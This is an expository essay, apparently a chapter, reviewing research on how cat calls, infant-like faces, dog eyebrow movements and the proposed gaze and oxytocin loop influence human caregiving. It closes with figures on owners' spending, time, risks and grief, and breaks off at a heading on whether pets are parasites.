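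Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Meow?*, gave 225 adults the easier task of choosing which of three situations a meow came from. For the most typical meow from each situation, 40% correctly recognised a cat waiting for food, 33% a cat being brushed, and 27% a cat alone in an unfamiliar room. Guessing would give 33%, and the researchers judged none of these results reliably better than that. The test used only six recordings, all of Maine Coons with the same owner, so other meows might give different figures. Computers can classify such meows accurately, so the sounds do differ, and people mostly miss the differences. Cat owners did somewhat better than non-owners. An earlier study by Ellis and colleagues found that owners did better than chance with their own cat but not with a stranger's.

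A meow can influence people even if, as these results suggest, they can't tell from it what the cat wants. A baby's cry doesn't specify its cause either, and parents find out by going to look. An owner who hears a meow can do the same, and will often see an empty bowl or a closed door. The meow only has to bring the owner over, so by itself it gives the cat little control over what the owner does next.

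It is uncertain how often cats' calls get people to act. None of the studies that played the calls to people measured whether listeners would get up or feed a cat. McComb and colleagues, for example, asked people how urgent a purr sounded. By contrast, researchers who played cuckoo calls to warblers counted how much food the birds brought.

People's ratings may exaggerate how distracting rough sounds are. *Are nonlinear vocal phenomena as distracting as people think?* (Anikin, 2025) reports ten experiments with babies' cries and adults' wordless vocalisations. People rated the rough ones as distracting and annoying, but roughness did little to draw their attention when they heard a different sound in each ear, and it did not noticeably worsen their performance on memory and sorting tasks. Other researchers have found that people make more mistakes while a baby is crying than during other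 noises, so cries probably do distract people. Anikin's results suggest that roughness is not the main reason, and that an unpleasant sound can be easier to ignore than people think.

A sound played in a laboratory is easier to ignore than a cat purring at home in one important respect, because it soon stops whatever the listener does. McComb's cat Pepo kept purring until she fed him. An owner who ignores the first few minutes has to ignore the next few as well. Filling the bowl ends the noise at once, so the owner learns to do it, and the cat learns that purring gets it fed.

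## How infant-like faces trigger care

Most adults like looking at a baby's face, so a baby can hold their attention without crying. In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain physical features of small children, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, make people feel tender and want to look after them. A cat that looks enough like a baby could benefit from the same response.

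Lorenz listed a large head, a domed forehead, big eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks, and later added clumsy movement. He proposed that these features act as an innate releaser, a trigger for an inborn pattern of behaviour. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, checked the German original and found that later authors often misreport it, with many including a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz did not list.

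Lorenz's famous drawing is often misread as comparing young animals with adults. It shows the heads of a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese and a robin, which people find lovable, beside those of a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole, which they don't. The animals are all adults, so Lorenz was already claiming that a grown animal can have the features that make a child appealing.

### Turning the list into measurements

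Lorenz judged these features by eye and took no measurements. Later researchers tested them with simple line drawings, but the results may not apply well to real babies. In 1979 Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald used photographs and found that people rated babies with large eyes and foreheads as cuter, though those babies might also have had nicer hair or more symmetrical faces.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), avoided this problem by comparing each baby with altered versions of itself. They measured six proportions in photographs of 40 babies aged 7 to 13 months with neutral expressions. They then edited the photographs of 17 of these babies to make a "high" version of each face, with more pronounced baby schema, and a "low" version, with less. To keep the faces looking normal, they held every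 proportion within two standard deviations of the average, a range that includes the great majority of babies.

| Proportion | Average baby | Permitted range | Change in the high version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face width, as % of head length | 63% | 58–69% | Wider |
| Forehead length, as % of the length from the top of the nose to the chin | 131% | 109–152% | Longer |
| Eye width, as % of face width | 18.5% | 16.7–20.3% | Wider |
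| Nose length, as % of head length | 14.8% | 13.0–16.6% | Shorter |
| Nose width, as % of face width | 24.3% | 21.1–27.5% | Narrower |
| Mouth width, as % of face width | 28.4% | 24.2–32.6% | Narrower |

The low versions had the opposite changes. Each face's overall score was the average of its six deviations from the typical baby, with a small nose or mouth counting as positive. The high versions averaged 1.0 standard deviation above the typical baby and the low versions 1.1 below.

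Students then saw all 51 faces in random order for four seconds each. One group of 62 rated how cute each baby was, from 1 to 5. A separate group of 44 rated how much each baby made them want to take care of it. No one answered both questions, so the second group could not repeat a cuteness rating they had just given.

Both men and women rated the high versions cutest and the low versions least cute. Women's wish to take care of the baby followed the same order. Men also felt less inclined to care for the babies in the low versions, but their wish to provide care did not differ reliably between the high versions and the unaltered photographs.

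The experiment gives good evidence that these proportions affect how people feel about a baby, since little else differed between the versions. It doesn't show that a more extreme face would have a stronger effect, because the researchers stayed within the natural range and did not test a supernormal stimulus, such as a cartoon character whose eyes fill half its face. The students also reported only how much they wanted to care for the baby, and they knew they would not have to do it.

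### Does a cute face activate the brain's reward system?

The same team looked for a brain response that might explain the ratings (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*). They showed the 51 faces to 16 women who had never given birth while a scanner tracked blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are more active. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, responded more strongly to the high versions than to the others. They concluded that a cute face acts as an incentive that draws people towards a baby, even one they aren't related to. They noted that the experiment could not separate the effects of evolution from those of culture.

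In a later study with a very similar design, the reward regions did not respond more strongly to the high versions. Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, scanned 23 women who had also never given birth, once after a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin and once after a placebo. The women again rated the high versions cutest, at 2.01 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.90 for the unaltered faces and 1.44 for the low versions. The clearest difference in brain response was in the amygdala, which responded more to the least cute faces, perhaps because they looked unusual.

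It is unclear why the results differ. Motherhood can't explain the lack of an effect in the later study, though some other studies that found no effect had tested mothers. All the women in the later study were taking the contraceptive pill, which might matter, but 11 of the 16 in the earlier study also used hormonal contraceptives. Both samples were small, so either result could be due to chance. The effect on cuteness ratings is much better established than the effect on reward.

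The later study did find that, after the placebo, women who described themselves as more nurturing had a stronger response to babies' faces in the putamen, another region associated with reward. The link held at all three levels of cuteness, so it may reflect an interest in babies generally.

### Kittens, teddy bears and cars

People also respond to infant-like features in other species. Archer and Monton (2010), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, asked 163 people to rate the attractiveness of 18 faces from 1 to 7. Puppies averaged 5.66, human babies 5.64 and kittens 5.41. The ratings for babies did not differ reliably from those for puppies or kittens. Adult cats with infant-like features scored 4.64, and those without them scored 3.37. The difference was much smaller for adult dogs, which scored 5.16 with the features and 4.91 without them. Teddy bears with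 infant-like features also scored higher on average, but only because of one of the two pairs of bears.

Some of these gaps may reflect the particular animals chosen, since each category had just two photographs. Comparing altered versions of the same face is a better test. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) did this with human, dog and cat faces in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*. They showed the pictures to children aged three to six and tracked their eyes. The alterations affected both how cute the children found the faces and where they looked. In pictures of adults, the children looked longer at the more infant-like version.

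Enlarging a cat's eyes makes it look more like a human baby but not more like a kitten. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that eyes take up about 15% of a kitten's face and 16% of an adult cat's, and that the share doesn't differ between puppies and adult dogs. They also describe an experiment in which looking at cute puppies changed how cute people then found human babies, much as looking at cute babies did. This suggests that people judge puppies and babies by a shared standard.

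People respond to infant-like features even on cars. In *Isn't It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) altered pictures of car fronts to make them more baby-faced, for example by enlarging the headlights. The 57 participants rated these cars as cuter than the originals, and their facial muscle activity also showed a more positive response. The effect was just as strong the second time they saw the pictures.

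Still, people do not respond to pets exactly as they do to babies. In Archer and Monton's study, parents found human babies more attractive than non-parents did, but this was not true of puppies or kittens. Owners who were more attached to their own pets gave higher ratings to puppies and kittens (a correlation of 0.35), but their attachment was barely correlated with their ratings of babies (0.05). If a strong bond with a pet came mainly from a strong response to babies, one would expect the correlation with baby ratings to be higher.

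### Wanting to protect or wanting to play

Lorenz thought cuteness makes people want to act like parents. The psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt proposed instead that it makes people want to engage socially in general, for example by playing, talking or making friends. On their view, a cute face makes people treat its owner as a member of their social circle, and care is only one possible result.

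*The construct of cuteness* (Golonka, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence on whether cuteness makes people feel playful or parental. After seeing cute products, consumers tended to choose more indulgent treats for themselves, which fits a playful mood better than a parental one. However, looking at pictures of cute animals also improved people's performance on tasks that need careful hand movements, which might be expected if cuteness prepares them to handle something fragile.

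The engagement view also fits how a baby's mood affects its appeal. *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that paired babies' neutral faces with happy or sad expressions and sounds. People found the babies cuter when the pairings were mostly happy, and made more effort to see them again. They did not find the babies cuter when the pairings were mostly sad, and made less effort to see them. Similarly, *A Theory of Cuteness as Developmental Investment* (Garsmeur and Baumard) argues that a purely protective account cannot explain why children seem cutest when they are sociable and curious rather than helpless.

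A third proposal, from Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues (2019) in *Too Cute for Words*, is that cuteness evokes *kama muta* (Sanskrit for "moved by love"), the feeling people have when a bond suddenly deepens. In their study of 356 people, videos of cute subjects evoked more of this feeling than videos of less cute ones, and more still when the subjects were interacting.

The parental and engagement views overlap because babies need people to play with, talk to and feed them. The two views differ most in cases of distress. A crying baby needs care urgently but isn't at its cutest, so a cry and a cute face probably influence people in partly different ways. The cry makes people want to end the distress, while the face makes them want to come closer and stay.

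The engagement view seems to fit pets better. In their review *Pet Face* (2016), Borgi and Cirulli argue that cats and dogs are more than substitutes for babies, and that they meet needs for attention and intimacy much as friends do. Sociability can still lead to a great deal of care, since an owner who likes a cat's company may feed it for 15 years.

### Is the baby schema a useful biological concept?

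Kawaguchi and Waller mainly object that researchers use "baby schema" in two ways. Some mean any infant's face as opposed to an adult's, while others mean the degree to which a face of any age has certain features. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other. For example, people might notice babies quickly because they recognise them as babies, whatever the size of their eyes. The 2026 study *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* widens the term further by applying it to people's names and to AI avatars, and treats cuteness as the viewer's reaction rather than a property of the face.

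The standard measurements have problems too. Researchers chose the six proportions in advance, and several studies have found that eye size alone is a poor predictor of how cute a baby looks. When another team scored the faces of Barbary macaques on these proportions, the scores did not match people's judgments of how cute or young the monkeys were.

It is also uncertain whether the response is innate. Three-year-olds already show it, but they could have learned it from picture books and soft toys. In one study, babies aged 3.5 and 6 months looked longer at adults than at other babies. Estimates of when children begin to prefer infants' faces to adults' range from seven to fourteen years of age.

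The largest gap in the evidence is whether animals with more infant-like features get more care from their own species. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that tests this. Chimpanzees seem to rely more on the colour of an infant's face than on its shape. A strong response to infant-like facial proportions may therefore be unique to humans, whose babies need an unusual amount of care from many people.

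A baby's facial proportions may not have evolved to attract care. Its eyes and brain grow earlier than the rest of its head, which is enough to produce big eyes and a high forehead. If that is the whole explanation, a baby's face is a cue to its age and not a signal. The flat face of a Pekinese fits the definition of a signal better, because people have bred certain dogs to look like infants, which has often harmed the dogs' health.

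These doubts matter more for the history of the response than for its present effects. A company selling a wide-eyed toy only needs people to like it, and there is fairly good evidence that they will. That evidence doesn't settle whether people will also make sacrifices for the toy.

### Do cuter cats find homes sooner?

Adopting a pet from a shelter can commit a person to years of feeding and vets' bills. In *The Effect of Baby Schema in Cats on Length of Stay*, Jack and Carroll (2022) tested whether cuteness affects people's choice of pet, using records from a shelter in Longford, Ireland, where adult cats stayed for 80 days on average. They cropped the cats' photographs to show only the face and asked people recruited through social media to rate them from 1 to 5.

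The researchers first analysed 77 cats with complete records. Only cuteness predicted how long a cat stayed at the shelter, and it explained about 7% of the variation. Age, sex, coat colour, the wording of the advert and whether the cat had to go with a companion did not predict length of stay. The researchers then added 88 cats with less complete records, for a total of 165. In this larger group, cuteness, age, sex, coat colour and the reason the cat had come to the shelter together predicted almost none of the variation.

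The established face measurements, Archer and Monton's forehead ratio and the proportions used by Glocker and colleagues, did not reliably predict which cats people found cute. Inconsistent ratings are unlikely to be the reason, because the 77 cats in both surveys received very similar scores each time, with a correlation of 0.93. Eye roundness was a much better predictor, explaining about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

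Jack and Carroll call their results inconclusive, and the design could have hidden a real effect. The study covered one shelter, many photographs were dim or off-centre, and no one had recorded how the cats behaved. It included only cats that someone eventually adopted, so it can't show whether plainer cats were more likely never to find a home. Excluding kittens, which tend to find homes faster than adults, made sense for studying differences between adults, but it removed the animals with the strongest infant-like appeal.

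### Why liking a face may not lead to action

The shelter result is consistent with the rating experiments, because a face can affect how people feel and still make little difference to which cat they take home. Glocker and colleagues changed the face and kept almost everything else the same, which is the best way to test whether a face has any effect. Shelter visitors compare cats that differ in many ways at once. Earlier studies found that people who adopt an adult cat care most about its behaviour, and that playful cats which approach visitors are more likely to be adopted.

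The effort an action takes also matters. Giving a kitten a top rating or sharing its picture takes only seconds. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred to adopt, or give a toy to, the cuter of two infants or two puppies. But the choices were hypothetical, and choosing between two pictures does not show that someone would adopt either one.

Some evidence links faces to real behaviour. Glocker and colleagues cite a study in which adults whose faces had enlarged eyes and lips received more help than adults with more mature faces. Mothers of more attractive babies are more affectionate and playful with them, and premature babies whom nurses find more attractive thrive better. The findings about mothers and nurses are correlations, though, and a baby may look more attractive because it is doing well.

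A high cuteness rating for a pet, toy or robot is therefore weak evidence that it has influence over people. People will probably look at it longer and want to interact with it. In a shelter, that may be enough to make a visitor stop at a cat's cage, but the cat's behavior after that probably matters more.

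## How dogs use eyebrows and gaze

When a dog pulls up the inner ends of its eyebrows, an expression known as puppy dog eyes, its eyes look taller and larger, which brings its face a little closer to the baby schema. Suggestive but thin evidence, including one well-known study, links the movement to faster adoption from shelters. Later dissections have made it hard to defend another study's claim that dogs evolved a muscle for the movement while living with people.

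### Eyebrows and adoption

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, studied dogs at four British shelters. To limit differences between breeds, they used only the most common group, bull breeds such as Staffordshire bull terriers. A researcher walked up to each kennel and stood with one hand out while a camera recorded the dog for two minutes. Trained coders then counted its facial movements. The team excluded two dogs that had waited more than 80 days for a home, leaving 27.

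Dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often tended to leave the shelter sooner. The researchers fitted this curve to the data:

y = 114.12 × x^−0.515

Here x is the number of brow raises in two minutes and y is the predicted number of days before adoption. The predicted wait is about 50 days for a dog with 5 raises, 35 days for one with 10, and 28 days for one with 15, so each additional raise shortens it by less. Each doubling of the number of raises cuts the predicted wait by about 30%, because 2^−0.515 is roughly 0.70. The curve explained 39% of the variation in waiting time, compared with the 7% that cuteness ratings explained in the smaller group of Irish shelter cats.

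The study is correlational, so brow raises may simply go along with something else that adopters like. The correlation may also be due to chance, because the researchers checked 12 characteristics of the dogs against waiting time, including ear movements, tail wagging and age. Even if 12 independent measures had no real connection with adoption, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The standard correction lowers that threshold to about 0.004, and the correlation for brow raises had a p-value of 0.008. As Waller and colleagues point out, none of their correlations survives the correction. The fitted curve has a lower p-value, but they chose it after looking at the data, which makes a good fit easier to get.

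By contrast, dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer to be adopted. Waller and colleagues took this as a sign that adopters respond more to a juvenile face than to real indications of a friendly temperament. But the wagging result fails the same correction, so it is weak evidence too.

Even if adopters respond to the eyebrows, it isn't clear why. People raise their own inner eyebrows when they are sad, so a visitor may see an unhappy dog and want to comfort it. The movement also exposes more of the white of the eye, which people may find appealing. Waller and colleagues suggest that the infant-like look and the sad look could be connected, if sad faces seem vulnerable partly because they look younger.

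### Did dogs evolve a muscle for it?

If people have favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows for thousands of years, dogs' faces may have changed as a result. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, looked for such a change by dissecting the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves. Most of the facial muscles were alike. The main difference was in a small muscle that lifts the inner eyebrow, the levator anguli oculi medialis. The dogs had it as a separate muscle, while the wolves had only sparse fibres or a tendon that merged with the muscle around the eye. (The exception among the dogs may have been a Siberian husky. The paper's table lists the husky as lacking the brow muscle, but its text says that a neighbouring muscle was missing.)

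The researchers also compared how 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves behaved when a stranger stood facing them for two minutes. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows a median of 10 times, and the wolves a median of twice. Only dogs made the most intense movements. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people had, perhaps unconsciously, cared more for dogs that raised their eyebrows, and that this had changed dogs' anatomy in about 33,000 years.

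However, comparing only dogs and wolves doesn't show whether dogs gained the muscle or wolves lost it. More distant relatives can help, because if they also have the muscle, the common ancestor of dogs and wolves probably had it and wolves lost it.

In *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024) dissected ten coyotes and found a well-developed brow muscle in every one. Coyotes sometimes interbreed with dogs, so the researchers analysed DNA from four of the animals and found no significant dog ancestry. Other anatomists have found the muscle in African wild dogs, which are more distantly related to domestic dogs than coyotes are.

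de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, then found it in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, including the maned wolf and the crab-eating fox. The ancestors of these species split from those of wolves and dogs about 9 to 10 million years ago, long before there were any people to influence.

Some foxes seem to lack a distinct version of the muscle. In *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (2024), Sexton, Diogo and colleagues examined ten animals and found it in dogs and coyotes, though it was hard to make out in one coyote. They could not clearly separate it from the surrounding muscle in two red foxes and two grey foxes. The muscle may therefore vary across the dog family, but several species that people never domesticated clearly have it.

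The simplest explanation is that dogs inherited the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it. Dogs' ancestors could also have lost it and then regained it during domestication, but that requires an extra step. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out some role for people. The evidence that wolves lost the muscle comes from only four animals, two of them from Michigan, in a region where wolves have interbred with other species. Dissecting more wolves of known ancestry would help show whether grey wolves did largely lose it.

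Domestication may have changed how dogs' facial muscles work without adding a new muscle. De Souza-Junior and colleagues describe research showing that dogs' facial muscles have a larger share of fast-twitch fibres, which suit quick expressions and barking, while wolves' have more slow-twitch fibres, which suit a long howl. According to their summary, one Siberian husky had a low share of slow fibres that still resembled the wolf pattern, so it is unclear how cleanly this difference separates dogs from wolves.

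### Eyebrows that move with the eyes

A dog might raise its eyebrows to get a person's attention, or its eyebrows might just move when it looks around. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (*‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, 2021) trained 21 pet dogs, 20 Labradors and one Labrador cross, to wait at a window for food or a toy. In one version of the test, a machine delivered the reward. In the other, a woman sat behind the window, looked at the dog with a gentle smile and handed over the reward.

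The dogs raised their eyebrows more with the machine than with a person, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they did it to communicate with people. The dogs always took the machine test first, which could have affected the comparison, but the number of brow raises did not change reliably over the course of either test.

The researchers then examined the dogs' eyes in 95 three-second clips. They recorded 211 events in which the eyes moved, the inner eyebrows rose, or both. In 198 of them (94%), the eyes moved while the eyebrows were rising or already tense. In the other 13, the eyebrows rose without an eye movement. The eyes never moved while the eyebrows were relaxed. Bremhorst and colleagues think that the dogs looked around more when they had no face to watch, and that their eyebrows moved along with their eyes.

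Looking up could also explain an earlier result. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017), from Kaminski's group, reported that dogs raised their inner eyebrows more when a person faced them than when she turned her back. The person was standing, so dogs had to look up to see her face, and they had less reason to look up when she faced away. *Audience effect on domestic dogs’ behavioural displays and facial expressions* (2022) found no significant difference in brow raises between its test conditions.

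Bremhorst and colleagues make a similar objection to the comparison of dogs with wolves. Shelter dogs often get little human company, so a visitor may interest them more than a wolf in an animal park. The dogs' kennels were also probably smaller than the wolves' enclosures, which would have kept the dogs closer to the visitor and made them look up more steeply.

Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour*, made a fairer comparison by testing 11 hand-raised dogs and 11 hand-raised wolves kept in similar conditions at the same research centre. Familiar people greeted the animals through a fence for a minute without touching them. The dogs still kept their inner eyebrows raised for longer than the wolves, but they also spent more time looking at the person.

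The people also made more facial movements towards the dogs than towards the wolves, and they smiled at the dogs for longer. The experiment couldn't establish whether the dogs' behaviour encouraged the smiles or the smiles affected the dogs, so it doesn't show that domestication caused the difference in eyebrow movements.

The link with eye movements also suggests another explanation for the shelter study's result. A dog that keeps looking up at visitors will raise its eyebrows often, and visitors may choose it because it seems interested in them. The eyebrow movements would then predict adoption without causing it.

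### An old movement can still exploit a human bias

The muscle's age doesn't settle whether people respond to the eyebrow movement. Female túngara frogs seem to have been sensitive to the chuck before any male produced it, whereas the ancestors of dogs probably made the movement before there were people to see it. When they began to live near humans, they may already have looked up in a way that made their eyes seem larger. People who were sensitive to large eyes or sad faces could have responded from the start.

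On this account, the brow raise began as a by-product of looking at something, and would become a signal only if its effect on people helped to shape it. This could have happened through breeding, if dogs that moved their eyebrows more got more food and raised more puppies. It could also happen within one dog's life, if the dog learned that looking up at someone in a particular way brought food. Neither process requires a new muscle. Kaminski and colleagues acknowledge that shelter adoptions can contribute to selection through breeding only if the adopted dogs later breed.

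Experiments on dogs' eyebrows have measured how dogs use them much more than how people react. Researchers could better test their influence by showing visitors matched videos of the same dog, looking in the same direction, with its eyebrows raised or relaxed. They could then see whether raised eyebrows affect how often people ask to meet the dog when its attention to them is the same.

### The proposed oxytocin loop

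A dog's gaze may itself affect people. Dogs look at people readily, and some studies have found that dogs faced with a problem they can't solve look back at a person, while wolves don't. According to one prominent theory, these looks also engage the biology of bonding between mothers and infants.

The theory centres on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a messenger in the brain. It is important in birth and nursing, and in many mammals it is involved in bonding between mothers and infants and between mates. It also affects the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and social behaviour. Its effects vary with the situation and the individual, so a rise in oxytocin is not a direct measure of love.

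In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed in *Science* that gaze and oxytocin reinforce each other in dogs and their owners. When a dog looks at its owner, the owner's oxytocin rises. The owner then strokes and talks to the dog more, which raises the dog's oxytocin and encourages it to keep looking. The researchers argued that this loop developed as dogs and people evolved together. Kaminski and colleagues later cited it as evidence that dogs had "hijacked the human caregiving response".

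In the first of two experiments, Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin in urine before and after owners spent 30 minutes with their animals, which were 28 dogs and 11 hand-raised wolves. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners longest and in those dogs' owners. It did not rise in the other dogs, or in the wolves and their owners. In the second experiment, they gave dogs oxytocin and looked for changes in the dogs' behaviour and in their owners' oxytocin.

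### Was it the dogs or their owners?

In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the first experiment. They noticed that 82% of the dog owners were women, compared with 55% of the wolf owners. This difference matters because an earlier study had found that oxytocin rose in women, but not in men, after they interacted with their dogs.

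In the reanalysis, women's oxytocin tended to rise whether they owned a dog or a wolf, while men's stayed the same or fell slightly. In random pairs of a woman and a man, the woman would have the larger increase 69% of the time. In random pairs of a dog owner and a wolf owner, the dog owner would have the larger increase 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The effect of the owner's sex narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), while the effect of species was far from it (p = 0.662).

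Kekecs and colleagues also questioned the original paper's test of the effect of gaze. The paper found that longer gazes went with a larger rise in oxytocin among dog owners, but it found no significant link among wolf owners. That difference in significance does not establish that the groups differ, especially when one of them is small. Even if the link had been just as strong with wolves as with dogs, a test with 11 wolves would have missed it 71% of the time.

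Kekecs and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of gaze differed between dogs and wolves and found no significant difference. However, their experiment was too small to show whether a wolf's gaze affects its owner as much as a dog's does. They estimated that a reliable comparison would need 44 animals of each species.

Fiset and Plourde (2015), in another commentary with the same title, asked why the loop appeared only in dogs that gazed for a long time. If it had evolved in dogs as a species, it would probably be more widespread. They suggested that some dogs and owners might learn to gaze at each other because both find it rewarding. They also noted that at least one member of the research team had taken part with his own two dogs, and could have looked at them for longer because he knew what the study was about.

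### Later studies of oxytocin

Researchers have since tested whether friendly contact reliably raises oxytocin. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, studied 20 dogs and their female owners. In different sessions, each owner spent 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, cuddling a dog she knew less well, or stroking a furry toy dog. In another session, she stroked her own dog with an artificial hand while wearing dark glasses and looking away to prevent eye contact.

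Overall, oxytocin did not reliably rise in dogs or owners, and the type of contact made no reliable difference. Oxytocin rose by more than 10% in 13 of the 20 owners after they cuddled their own dogs, but also in 12 of 19 after they stroked the toy. With so much variation, a rise after contact with a dog is weak evidence that the dog caused it.

In *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions*, Powell, Edwards and colleagues (2019) studied 26 dogs in a crossover trial. Owners were to walk their dogs for about 15 minutes on one day and pet, talk to or play with them at home on another, in random order. The dogs' oxytocin did not change significantly after either activity, even in dogs whose owners reported a strong bond.

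In Powell and colleagues' trial, urinary oxytocin rose after friendly contact by an average of 7 picograms per milligram of creatinine, which researchers use to adjust for how dilute the urine is. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 27 to a rise of 41, so a real increase remains possible. The dogs were also all male, and in several earlier studies, giving dogs oxytocin made only females gaze at people more.

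Studies of saliva have been more encouraging. *A Scoping Review on Salivary Oxytocin and Vasopressin Measurement in the Dog* (De Santis, Soncin and colleagues, 2025) found that dogs' oxytocin rose in every study that gave them 5 to 10 minutes of controlled, friendly contact. In one of these studies, though, it fell in dogs that resisted the sampling or did not relax while their owners stroked them. Some of the rises came after contact with strangers, so they can't all reflect an established bond. Oxytocin did not change significantly during therapy sessions or walks.

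Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. De Santis and colleagues report that different laboratory methods can give very different oxytocin values for dogs' saliva. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues got inconsistent results when they retested stored urine samples. It is also unclear how well oxytocin in urine reflects activity in the brain. Dogs often don't empty their bladders fully, so a sample may contain urine from before the test.

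### What life with people may add

The strongest test of the evolutionary claim would compare dogs and wolves with similar lives. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021), in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release*, compared 11 dogs and 10 wolves that people had raised by hand and that now lived in packs. In these animals, more physical contact with people was not associated with higher oxytocin. The researchers then tested ten pet dogs and found that more contact with the owner was associated with higher oxytocin. The samples were small, but the results suggest that this oxytocin response depends more on life as a pet than on domestication.

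It is also doubtful that a dog's gaze immediately calms its owner. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* (2023) used heart recordings to estimate activity in the part of the nervous system that helps the body rest, and found no change in owners when their dogs looked at them. The dogs showed less of this activity when looking at their owners than at strangers, which may mean that they were uneasy, although the researchers did not control for movement. The difference was larger in dogs that had lived with their owners longer, and the researchers suggest that dogs learn to use their gaze by living with people.

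A dog could learn to influence people with its gaze even if the oxytocin loop hypothesis is wrong, much as a cat can learn which call gets it fed.

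## What pets gain from people, and whether it is manipulation

Most experiments on purrs, faces and eyebrows measured how people felt or what they preferred. Owners' sacrifices for their pets are easier to count. Owners spend a good deal of money and time on their pets, and occasionally risk their own safety for them.

### What owners give up

The average American household spent $867 on pets in 2023, more than on alcohol ($637) or footwear ($444), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on Pets*. For 2025, the figures in the American Pet Products Association's *U.S. Pet Industry Reaches $158 Billion in 2025* (2026) work out at about $1,660 for each of the 95 million households with a pet. Pet spending rose by about 4.5% a year between 2021 and 2024, more slowly than spending on food (7%) or housing (5.1%), according to ASU News' *Inside America's $147 billion love affair with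 pets* (2026).

On an average day in 2025, 19.5% of Americans aged 15 or over spent time on animals and pets, and 17.3% looked after children in their household, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. In 2003, 13.2% spent time with pets, according to the National Association of Realtors. In 2025, those who looked after children spent just over two hours a day on it, while those who spent time on pets averaged 44 minutes. The Bureau's survey counts only a person's main activity, so watching television with a cat on one's lap counts as television.

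Some owners also take risks for their pets. Heath and Linnabary (2015), in *Challenges of Managing Animals in Disasters in the U.S.*, attribute 20% to 30% of failures to evacuate to pet ownership. This happens mainly in households without children and becomes more common as the number of pets increases. However, *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene* found that owning a pet did not significantly raise the likelihood of staying. About half of the owners who stayed (20 people) said that pets had strongly influenced them, for reasons such as having no way to transport the animal or nowhere to take it. Slightly more (26) wanted to watch over their property, and 23 didn't think the storm was a threat.

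People who stay home with a dog during a flood may do so out of devotion, or because they don't know of a shelter that takes dogs. Devotion does seem to be enough to keep some people at home. The review *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters* describes Australians who were unwilling to leave without their pets even when their own lives were in danger.

People also grieve for pets. In *No pets allowed*, Hyland (2026) surveyed 975 adults in the United Kingdom. Of those who had lost both a pet and a person, 21% named the pet's death as the most distressing. Some of them may have lost only a cousin or an aunt, so this doesn't show that they loved the pet more than their closest relatives. Among people whose worst loss was a pet, 7.5% met the symptom criteria for prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis that officially requires the death of a person. The rate was 21.3% among people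 whose worst loss was a child. The review *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* cautions that the 7.5% figure comes from a single Western study whose sample was not random.

### A pet or a stranger

In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (2013), Topolski, Weaver and colleagues asked 573 people to imagine that a bus was about to hit a pet and a person, and that there was time to save only one. The researchers varied who the person was and whether the pet belonged to the participant or to someone else.

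| Person in danger | Women who would save their own pet instead | Men who would save their own pet instead |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| Stranger from the same town | 41.9% | 27.3% |
| Distant cousin | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Best friend | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Grandparent | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Sibling | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Overall, 40.2% of participants would save their own pet over the tourist, but only 12.6% would save someone else's pet. Other people's dogs have big eyes and mobile eyebrows too, so most of the effect must come from the owner's relationship with a particular animal.

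About 60% of the people who explained why they would save their pet over the tourist mentioned their bond with the pet or with animals in general. Another 27% shifted the responsibility elsewhere, for example by saying the tourist should have been smart enough to get out of the way.

These percentages may be higher than in the general population, since Topolski and colleagues recruited some participants through a social website for pet owners, and about two-thirds were women. The choice was also imaginary, and the researchers point out that people might behave quite differently if the bus were real.

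### Archer's argument that pets are parasites

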